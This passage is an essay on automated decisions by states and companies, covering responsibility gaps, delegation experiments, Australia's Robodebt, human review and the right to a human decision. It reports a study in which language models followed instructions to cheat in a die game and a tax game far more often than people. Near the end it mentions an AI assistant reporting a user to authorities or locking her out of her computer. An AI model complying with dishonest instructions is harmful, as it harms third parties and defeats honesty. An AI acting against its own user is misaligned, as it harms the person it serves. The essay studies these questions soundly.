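What people can foresee also changes with experience. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, so one could at least argue that he hadn't been negligent. Nobody would accept that excuse today. Likewise, someone who installed a learning system in 2004 had a better excuse than someone who installs one now, after two decades in which such systems have surprised their owners.

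The officials also had more control than the argument implies. They chose to use the model, and they could have written to people before stopping their money. The same encyclopedia article discusses American judges who relied on risk scores without fully understanding them, because the method was proprietary. Such a judge can't be expected to explain the score, but she knows she doesn't understand it, and anyone she sends to prison can reasonably ask why she relied on it.

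Many supposed gaps in responsibility are cases where too many people are at fault. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six cancer patients massive overdoses, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and a poor response to the first accident reports. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person, because other people's mistakes had also been necessary for the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The victim is in a similar position to someone facing a real gap, since everyone she approaches can point to someone else, much as the watchbird makers disclaim responsibility for what their machines do. But this problem is simpler to fix than a real gap, because an authority can name in advance the person who must answer for the system, provided it doesn't choose a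 reviewer who will take the blame for verdicts she never controlled.

An essay from the Institute for Ethics in AI proposes to avoid the gap by limiting what computers decide. It distinguishes original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, from derivative ones, such as refereeing a match. In its example, an emergency nurse follows the hospital's guidelines and gives a low priority to a young woman with chest pain, who has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible. A computer could make derivative decisions because someone else would answer for the original ones.

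This works for the nurse because somebody decided to write the guideline about young women. There is no such decision to trace in Nadia's case, since nobody wrote a guideline about people who move house three times in a year. The essay also classes judges as derivative, on the ground that they only implement existing laws. This repeats the argument from accepted standards and has the same weakness, because judges who pass sentence have to make moral decisions that the law left open.

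### What the people who delegate still owe

"Responsible" has several meanings, and the gap concerns only some of them. A storm can be responsible for a power cut, a caretaker for locking the doors, and a minister for a department whose staff she has never met. In *Computers in control*, Kuflik separates six senses of the word and asks in which of them a computer can be responsible for a decision. The distinction is useful because a computer may well be responsible in the way the storm is without relieving the minister of her own responsibility.

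Kuflik thinks people can reasonably defer to an expert, whether a person or a computer, but can't reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised, and be ready to withdraw the authority. This continuing duty includes asking Moor's questions about what a computer is competent to do and how anyone has shown this, because evidence from when a system was bought is a poor guide to how it performs three years later.

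This duty closes much of the gap. Perhaps nobody is to blame if the model cuts Nadia off in its first week, but if it has done the same to 300 women over two years, the officials are to blame for failing to notice, even if they could never have foreseen the original mistake. Kuflik warns that people become more fallible when they rely on programs so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind them. This makes oversight harder than it sounds, because staff in an office where nobody has interviewed a claimant for ten years may no longer be able to recognise a mistake.

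Other writers doubt that the gap is inevitable. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, imagines a red-light camera that takes the fine straight from the driver's bank account, with no appeal. He argues that this only moves responsibility from officials and judges to the people who write the code, though some people would call it the rule of law in its purest form. He wants particular people to be responsible for every automatic judgement and to have to explain it, because he thinks accountability will otherwise break down.

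The philosopher Peter Königs is even more sceptical. In 2022 he challenged those who believe in responsibility gaps to say more precisely when the gaps occur, and why anyone should worry about them if they do.

### Whether a gap would wrong anyone

Königs's second challenge is the harder one. Suppose the gap in Nadia's case is real, because everyone involved took great care and the error was a complete surprise. She has lost three months' money and there is nobody she can fairly blame. She might miss the chance to look a wrongdoer in the eye and say "you have wronged me", which, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI essay, can help a victim and can be a first step towards public recognition of what happened.

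But a careful human official could put her in the same position. He might make every check that anyone could reasonably expect and still stop her payments because another woman with the same name and date of birth had committed fraud. She couldn't fairly blame him either. Even if nobody was to blame, the office would still owe her the money, an explanation and probably an apology, because it had no right to withhold her payments.

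This is why comparing the gap in blame to bad weather doesn't quite work, though it can make the gap seem harmless. Unlike a storm that blows a tile onto Nadia's car, the state has obligations to her, because it deliberately set up a system to stop people's payments. The gap does not wrong her if the state accepts that it has to answer for the result and puts it right. An office would wrong her if it treated "nobody is to blame" as if it meant "nobody owes you anything". She would have a stronger complaint if officials had chosen the machine partly so that they could say this.

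The argument from the gap does not help Daniel, because his sentence was correct and so there was no wrongful harm for anyone to be blamed for. It is therefore mainly an objection to machines that make mistakes, and it weakens as mistakes become rarer and the ways of correcting them improve.

### How people behave when they delegate

A machine may also change the people who use it. The best evidence is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and reported them, earning one US cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents. An honest person would make 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would make 60.

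In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95 per cent |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75 per cent |
| A machine that learned from examples | Chose a set of example reports that was honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50 per cent |
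| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 per cent |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the machine conditions choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how wrong it feels to cheat. To cheat with written rules, a person has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two. With the dial, she can set the machine to seek profit without telling it to lie. This explanation is plausible, but participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern, so the experiments don't confirm it directly. The researchers also hadn't expected the fall from 95 to 75 per cent among participants who had to spell out the lie.

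People who turned the dial towards profit may not have seen this as dishonest. The result was much the same when the researchers replaced the labels with "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", which makes a simple misunderstanding of the wording less likely. But this result can't show what each person thought she was asking for, and the vagueness of the request was part of what the experiment tested.

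In the next study, researchers had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both machines and human agents, and recruited another 975 to act as the human agents. The people who wrote the instructions reported that about a quarter of them asked for some cheating. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The way people gave the instructions seems to have mattered more than whether the agent was a machine.

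When instructed to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, a tax game in which 35 per cent of declared earnings went to the Red Cross, the models complied with about 60 per cent of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such instructions, even though refusing cost them money.

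A rule-bound clerk might refuse her manager's order to falsify a claimant's file, where a computer might obey. Most people in these experiments refused dishonest instructions, but this difference between people and machines could disappear. The models obeyed less often when the researchers added a warning. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity did less. The models tested were also older, and newer ones may behave differently.

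An official's refusal isn't always admirable. A clerk who can refuse to falsify a file can also refuse to pay a claimant she dislikes. Dorfman and Harel describe an ideal official who sets her own judgement aside, so they would have to explain when she should stop deferring.

Distance seems to make it easier for people to obey harmful orders. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, suggests that a computer screen can act as a "moral buffer" between people and what they do. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. About 70 per cent refused to go on when that person was close to them, but only 35 per cent did when he was out of sight. An official who sees a name on a list is even more distant from the person affected. The comparison is suggestive, but Milgram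 wasn't studying computers, and his participants had an experimenter telling them to continue.

Neither set of experiments shows how officials would behave. The participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiments kept the money they cheated for, while a judge who sets the threshold of a bail program gains nothing from each extra prisoner. Nobody was coerced in the die-roll task, and everyone could tell a true report from a false one, whereas officials often work under standards that leave room for honest disagreement. Officials also have colleagues, and courts may examine their files, both of which could make them more careful. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

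Officials face pressures that the participants didn't. A minister who has promised to cut spending may be reluctant to write "stop the payments of anyone who moves house often", but willing to ask a supplier for a system that maximises savings. Researchers could test this by asking benefits staff either to write explicit rules or to set a dial between accuracy and savings, and counting how many innocent claimants lost their payments under each. If the staff behaved like the participants in the die-roll task, that would be a reason to make officials state their rules explicitly, even where a learned model was slightly more accurate.

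The participants also had more choice than most officials will. After trying the task both ways, 74 per cent said they would rather do it themselves next time. A clerk whose office has bought a fraud model usually can't make that choice.

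## Reasons, appeals and human review

Nadia could probably have got her benefits back in five minutes by telling the office that she had moved house to escape a violent husband. But she could say so only if the office told her that the moves had counted against her, and it would help only if somebody there had the power to act on her answer. Her complaint is about procedure:

1. An authority that coerces people owes them its reasons, a chance to answer, and a way to get a wrong decision corrected.
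2. Authorities that decide by machine often provide none of these.
3. So they wrong the people they coerce, even when the decision is correct.

A real fraudster could make the same complaint, because the office owed him a hearing as much as it owed Nadia one, so more accurate verdicts would not answer it. A machine that explained its decisions and heard appeals might, in which case the objection applies only to machines that lack these features. It is an objection in principle only if reasons or hearings have some value that only a person can give them.

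### What an authority owes the people it coerces

The American law professor Danielle Citron put the complaint in legal terms in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Due process is the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes someone's liberty or property. An American agency usually has to consult the public when it makes a rule, and usually has to give notice and some kind of hearing when it applies a rule to one person. Citron pointed out that a program can bypass both procedures. A programmer who misreads a benefits rule changes it for everyone without consulting the public, and the computer then applies the new rule without a hearing. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

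Citron's remedies include testing the software, publishing its code, and keeping an audit trail, which records the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer. An office could do all of this and still use the machine, so her objection depends on these safeguards being absent.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to look after one's own interests when dealing with an institution. If Nadia had known in advance that frequent moves looked suspicious, she could have told the office why she was moving. After the decision, she needs to know the reason in order to contest it. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any powerful institution, including one staffed entirely by clerks who won't explain their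 decisions. It is an objection to machines only if nobody can explain what the machine did.

Seth Lazar thinks that explaining the decision to Nadia would not be enough. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that members of a political community must be able to tell whether those with power over them are using it legitimately and have the authority to use it at all. The office could send every claimant a clear personal letter, and people outside it might still not discover that the model penalises women who leave violent men. The demand for public explanation also provides only a contingent objection to machines, because a system that people could inspect would meet that demand. Transparency would not meet Lazar's demand for proper authority, since a company with a perfectly transparent model would still have no right to fine drivers. But the neighbour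 with the radar gun would have no right to fine them either, so this part of his argument is not specifically about machines.

An explanation can also be accurate and nearly useless. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man whose judge had seen his COMPAS score before sentencing him complained on appeal to the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he could not examine how the program worked. According to *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the court replied that the program used only public data and facts he had supplied himself, so he could deny or explain them. This would have helped him if the program had recorded someone else's conviction. But Nadia's data were correct. She had moved three times, and she needed to challenge the conclusion the model drew from that.

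Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people have a general right to be given reasons for official decisions. Officials often act without giving any, as when an appeal court declines to hear a case, and he thinks a state that had to justify everything would be overwhelmed. He is probably right, but that alone doesn't permit a benefits office to take away someone's rent money without explanation. Huq also considers a narrower duty to have sound reasons for certain coercive acts, and argues that machine decisions can meet it too.

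### The averaging error in Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, demanded repayment before anyone had properly checked the debts. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran until late 2019. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. The agency, now called Services Australia, says that where differences remained unexplained, it calculated the debts by averaging the tax office's figures.

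Suppose Leah earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned 26,000 dollars during the year. That averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight over the 26 fortnights.

To see the effect, take a simplified benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 150. Someone earning 1,000 dollars would get:

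600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 175 dollars

| Each fortnight | While Leah worked | While she was on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $175 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights she seems to owe 5,525 dollars, and she actually owes nothing.

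For Leah, such errors would not cancel out even if she had been registered with the agency all year. Based on her actual earnings, she would have been entitled to nothing in the first half of the year and 7,800 dollars in the second. Based on her averaged earnings, she would have been entitled to 4,550 dollars over the whole year, so she would still appear to owe 3,250 dollars. This happens because the benefit can't fall below zero in fortnights when she earns a lot, and averaging moves some of that income into fortnights when she earns little, where it reduces her entitlement.

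Averaging is harmless if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have been harmless to Leah if the employer had given the exact dates of her job, because 26,000 dollars over 13 fortnights is 2,000 a fortnight. But the scheme often used whatever period the employer had indicated, according to a passage of the official report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert, analysed the government's data for the official inquiry. He found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, and that many people were on benefit for only part of a year, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. He wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

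### Who had to prove the debt

If a bank says that a customer owes it money, it normally has to prove the debt. Robodebt worked the other way round. The agency told people about a discrepancy and expected them to go online and explain it. If they didn't reply, or couldn't give enough detail, it could average their income and demand repayment.

BTW Media points out that staff had used tax data and averaging before. The scale and the online process were new, and recipients now had to enter old pay details or get records from their employers. The agency was looking for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who had waited tables that year might have to find payslips from a café that had since closed. If she couldn't, the agency treated her lack of proof as evidence that she owed the money.

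The scheme raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government that later set up the inquiry put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government of the day settled a class action and cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging.

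A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. APRA's summary, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), says the commission found that the scheme was inaccurate and breached the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She also found that the government had constantly misrepresented the scheme by claiming that it didn't change how income was assessed or debts were calculated.

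This argument from accepted standards was false. Most Australians presumably accepted that people should repay benefits they weren't entitled to. The law based that entitlement on what someone earned in each fortnight, but the scheme used a figure that could be a thousand dollars out. The computer may have carried out its instructions flawlessly, but they applied a different rule from the one parliament had passed. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the royal commission's report found people had known of the conflict with the law from the start.

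Robodebt is weaker evidence against machines than its name suggests. It used a coded rule that anybody could have applied on paper, and a clerk who averaged Leah's income by hand would have wronged her in the same way. Automation made it cheap for the government to do this to several hundred thousand people, and it removed many chances for an official to look at a file and notice something odd. Those are serious objections, but a lawful calculation and a proper check before each demand would have answered them.

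### Why successful appeals did not stop the scheme

People could appeal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, held in several cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The department didn't challenge his rulings in a higher forum, but it kept averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the next person to get a letter couldn't easily learn that somebody with the same complaint had already won.

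Holmes found it disheartening that the tribunal, the ombudsman and other watchdogs had not really hindered the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several changes to address this. It wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-instance decisions on social security, and the department to tell its head about significant rulings. It said that wherever the government automates decisions, it should offer a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also wanted staff to stop recovering a debt while someone was disputing it, unless the law expressly allowed recovery.

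That last recommendation matters a great deal to someone with no savings. If Leah has to pay 5,525 dollars before her appeal is heard, she may lose her flat even if she later wins.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

One way to protect people like Leah is to have an official check every decision before it takes effect. Nevada has planned something similar for disputed unemployment benefits. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes an AI tool that reads the hearing transcript and documents and recommends a ruling, which a human referee then signs or revises. Nevada aims to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. At that pace, a referee who used to finish two or three rulings in a working day could sign 96, but she probably wouldn't have time to read the transcripts.

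Governments have put a lot of trust in human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required human input to be "meaningful". An agency can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person click "approve". Giving officials discretion doesn't ensure that they use it well, and nobody has a reliable way to make their input meaningful.

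Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require. He thinks the policies make matters worse by giving the public a false sense of security and helping agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for bad tools. He would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. In remarks quoted in Hindi's *Green* (2025), he adds that oversight also fails because reviewers often have many cases and little time.

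Recent experiments support him. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between equally qualified job applicants of different races with the help of simulated AI recommendations. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. The recommendations influenced even some people who thought them poor or unimportant.

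The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported a similar result in 2025 from an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Nobody in either experiment got or lost a real job, and reviewers might take more care over a real person, though they would probably also have less time.

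Officer Silva, who rejected a fifth of Modesto's red-light camera cases, seems to be a counter-example, but he had a photograph and could judge each case without relying on the camera's conclusion. A judge given a risk score of 7 out of 10 has no similar evidence to examine, and neither does a manager given a ranked list of strangers. Human review probably works best when the reviewer has independent evidence about the specific question the machine decided, and enough time to use it.

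### Reviewers who overturn correct decisions

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and override a tool when they should have followed it. Huq cites studies in which probation officers overrode a risk tool and made its predictions less accurate overall. He also cites the American federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

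He applies this to Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story comes from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Taylor was refused housing assistance because an automatic background check wrongly flagged her, and she got it only after one conscientious official looked into the result. Huq argues that the seemingly obvious remedy, giving everyone in her position access to such an official, would also draw appeals from undeserving applicants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, and that the official won't always be able to tell who is deserving. The people who appeal may also be those with the most money or education, who don't necessarily have the best cases.

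Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and everybody appeals. The official corrects 80 of the 100 mistakes but also accepts 90 of the 900 people whom the machine rightly refused. After the appeals, 20 people are still wrongly refused and 90 are wrongly accepted, so the number of wrong decisions has risen from 100 to 110.

By that count, the appeals did harm, but the count treats wrongly refusing a family a home as no worse than wrongly giving a family one. Huq is right that the second mistake has a victim, since somebody on the waiting list may lose a place. Even so, many people would accept more mistakes in total if the state wrongly deprived fewer people of something they badly need. Criminal courts make this trade-off deliberately when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Whether an appeal is worth having depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which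 an accuracy rate doesn't measure.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who works alongside an automatic system and takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and in a similar way, blaming the person protects the system and whoever built it.

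The Nevada referee could easily end up taking the blame for the tool's mistakes. If the sixtieth ruling of her day wrongly denies a man his unemployment benefit, her signature is on it. Her managers can say that a human made the decision, although they chose the tool and gave her five minutes. In a report for the Council of Europe that Susienka quotes, the legal scholar Karen Yeung describes such reviewers as "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault". Yeung thinks they may also be understandably reluctant to intervene. A referee who wrongly overrules the tool is solely responsible for the mistake.

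*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* argues for demanding more of the machine because human reviewers are unreliable. According to a summary, the paper recommends keeping algorithmic tools out of high-stakes decisions, with a few exceptions, unless they are significantly better than people at the task. Given automation bias, nobody should install a tool in the hope that its users will catch its mistakes. This advice is sensible but hard to apply to sentencing, where judges disagree about what "better" would mean.

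### A hearing in a robot court

A hearing may be valuable even if it rarely changes the result. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested how much a hearing matters to the public. They asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or AI judge, and varied whether the parties got a hearing and whether they could understand the decision.

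People thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision people could interpret. An AI judge that did these things could seem about as fair as a human judge who didn't. The researchers concluded that better procedure could reduce the gap and perhaps eliminate it.

Participants' preference for the human had more to do with expecting an accurate result and thorough consideration than with doubts about whether the parties could have their say or whether the judge understood their point of view. This makes it harder to claim that the public shares Susienka's concern with recognition. Most participants seem to have had a contingent objection, which a sufficiently careful machine could answer.

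The experiments measured what people think is fair, and people can be wrong about that. Nadia might type three paragraphs about her husband into a box on a website, get a warm acknowledgement, and still have her payments stopped by a program that used none of what she wrote. She might rate the procedure quite highly until she found out. But a hearing has to be able to change the result, and this one could only make her feel better about losing.

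Huq suggests that the wish to talk to a human may be a passing taste that our children won't share. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, also says that public preferences may shift towards machines in time. If so, surveys are a poor basis for a permanent right to a human decision. They don't justify dismissing such a right either, because people would be worse off without reasons from the state even if they no longer expected any.

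### Article 22 and the courts

European lawmakers have tried since the 1970s to guarantee that a human makes the decision. A 1978 French law barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automatic profile of their personality. A 1995 European directive extended the idea but had little effect. Huq mentions only one German case about it, in which the court held that the rule didn't cover credit scoring.

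The present version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Someone who has consented or made a contract can still ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

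Whether the article applies depends almost entirely on the word "solely". Official guidance says that meaningful human review takes a decision outside the article, but Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that there is no agreed test of how good the review has to be. An employer or a bank could therefore try to avoid the rule by having a clerk sign off on the machine's decisions.

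In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made that harder. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. When a person who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The ruling is close to Moor's view of when a machine decides, and it reverses the outcome of the old German case.

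In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automatic check rated her a poor credit risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh its interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

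An explanation of this kind would have helped Nadia more than the Wisconsin court's answer helped Loomis. If the office had told her that it would have continued her payments if she had moved only once, she would have known exactly what to dispute. But the explanation wouldn't have told her how many other women the model had affected in the same way, which Lazar thinks the public needs to know.

Britain has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 and generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, unless they rely on especially sensitive data, such as facts about health or ethnic origin. People must be able to find out about such a decision, make representations, get a human to intervene, and contest it. These protections mostly apply after the decision, and a person who doesn't know her rights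 or can't face a dispute may never use them.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital law. It would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a company can treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the proposal becomes law.

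Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the reasons given for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to stop concentrating on humans in the loop and to find other ways of supporting human agency. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge an AI's decision, modelled on due process, alongside regulation of whole systems in advance.

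### Tasioulas and Huq on a right to a human decision

The philosopher John Tasioulas makes the case for human judges in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He thinks debates about AI judges focus too much on outputs, such as whether a ruling fits the law, and too little on the process that leads to them. He emphasises three features of a good process. The judge should be able to explain the decision. Somebody should be answerable for it, able to defend it as their own and take the criticism. And the process should be reciprocal, as in a human court, where citizens hold one another to account.

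A machine might one day manage the first, but the other two are harder to engineer because they concern the standing of whoever decides. Tasioulas's argument is therefore partly one of principle. He concludes only that replacing judges with machines has drawbacks that don't show up when results are compared, and he doesn't rule it out in every setting.

Susienka lists Huq alongside Tasioulas as an advocate of a right to a human decision. Despite his article's title, Huq is a critic of it. He goes through four possible grounds for the right and finds that none of them supports it in general:

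1. Machines are often more accurate than people, so accuracy tends to count against a human decision.
2. People do have an interest in taking part and being heard, but a human decision may not serve it, and adding human review can produce more errors.
3. The state should have sound reasons and should treat people as individuals, but machine decisions can rest on reasons, and human officials generalise too.
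4. Human decisions may have wider benefits, such as slowing down the use of state power or letting the law develop, but these are reasons to design institutions in a certain way and not rights that an individual holds.

Huq usefully points out that dealing with a human official can be less dignified than dealing with an impersonal process. A person applying for benefits may have to describe her failures to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and takes a dislike to her. She might much prefer to fill in a form. Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq would give her a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that uses sound data, meets industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

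Tasioulas could reply that the hurried stranger at least has to answer for what she does, but this is true only if someone makes her. Most claimants who get a rude official never see her held to account, so the comparison depends heavily on whether complaints have consequences. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally to defending machines by pointing to human failings, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

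Huq also argues that a human hearing will rarely add anything where the law fixes in advance which facts matter. Robodebt is a difficulty for this argument. The law had fixed the relevant fact, which was what Leah had earned in each fortnight. But she had the payslips and the agency didn't, so a hearing was the natural way to give it that information, even though she wasn't asking for mercy or an exception.

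He could fairly say that averaging was never well calibrated, and that correcting the formula would have done far more good than 400,000 hearings. But someone first had to discover that the formula was wrong, and the people best placed to discover this were those who knew they didn't owe the money. Huq allows that individual reviews may help detect faults in a system. If they do, an office that abolishes them to save money will have fewer ways to find those faults.

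Huq and Tasioulas are closer on criminal courts than their conclusions suggest. Huq thinks machines should not make decisions with ethical or normative components, now or in the foreseeable future, and says many questions in civil and criminal trials have such components. That would seem to rule out the machine that sentenced Daniel, because deciding what a burglar deserves is a moral judgement. But Huq also counts predictions about bail and sentencing among the tasks a machine could plausibly do. These views are consistent only if a court can separate the prediction from the decision about how to use it, and leaves that decision to a judge who has time to think about it.

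Huq and Tasioulas would still disagree about a machine that had become good at ethics. Huq's restriction would no longer apply, because it depends on what the technology can do. Tasioulas would continue to ask who was answerable for the sentence.

*The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) finds that people have usually justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. For benefits and debts, the analysis of the problem favours more specific protections than a human decision. Leah needed to see the calculation and to have the agency prove the debt before collecting it. She also needed an official who had her payslips, time to read them, and the power to cancel the demand. After her case, someone had to be able to change the formula.

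## Dismissals, account bans, weapons and AI agents

Leah could take her debt to a tribunal because she was dealing with the state. A driver whose app stops giving her work is dealing with a company, and a soldier targeted by an autonomous drone may have a few seconds and nobody to appeal to. An AI assistant may act against the person who switched it on. A company never claimed to act for the public, so the argument that only officials can act in the public's name has little force against it, and the other objections matter more here.

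How strong they are depends on how much force or loss the decision imposes, how much interpretation the standard needs, whether anyone can undo the result, and whether the person accepted the standard. Defenders of speed cameras have fairly good answers to all four questions.

| Decision | Force or loss | Interpretation needed | Can anyone undo it? | Did the person accept the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
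| Fining a driver by speed camera | Usually modest | Little, once officials have set the margin and defined one offence | Yes, with a refund | Most drivers accept the limit, though perhaps not strict enforcement |
| Dismissing a driver for low ratings | Her income | Little to apply a cut-off, a lot to tell whether she deserved the ratings | Mostly, with prompt reinstatement and back pay | By contract, often because she needed the work |
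| Suspending a driver for suspected fraud | Her income for a time | A lot, since it may depend on what she intended | Mostly, with back pay | Most drivers accept a ban on fraud |
| Closing an online account | Anything from a minor nuisance to the loss of a business | Little for spam, a lot for abuse | Usually, if the company has kept the data | She clicked "agree", perhaps without reading |
| Killing an enemy soldier | Death | Little if he is firing a tank, a lot if he may be surrendering | No | At most, he accepts that the enemy may lawfully attack him |
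| Reporting a user to the authorities | An investigation, and perhaps her reputation | A lot | Only partly | She may accept the law but not the assistant as an informer |
| Locking a user out of her computer | Her work, for hours or longer | A lot | Usually, if someone else has access | Usually not |

### Dismissal by software

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber 824,990,000 euros for decisions its software had made about drivers. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently blocked them for low ratings, without any person taking part. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) adds that Uber hadn't told the drivers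 that a machine was making these decisions, which made the decisions hard to contest.

Uber plans to appeal. It maintains that a person was always involved in permanent deactivations, and it calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud. A low number may be a good reason for a smaller fine, but it doesn't weaken the complaint of a driver who lost her income without anyone looking at her case.

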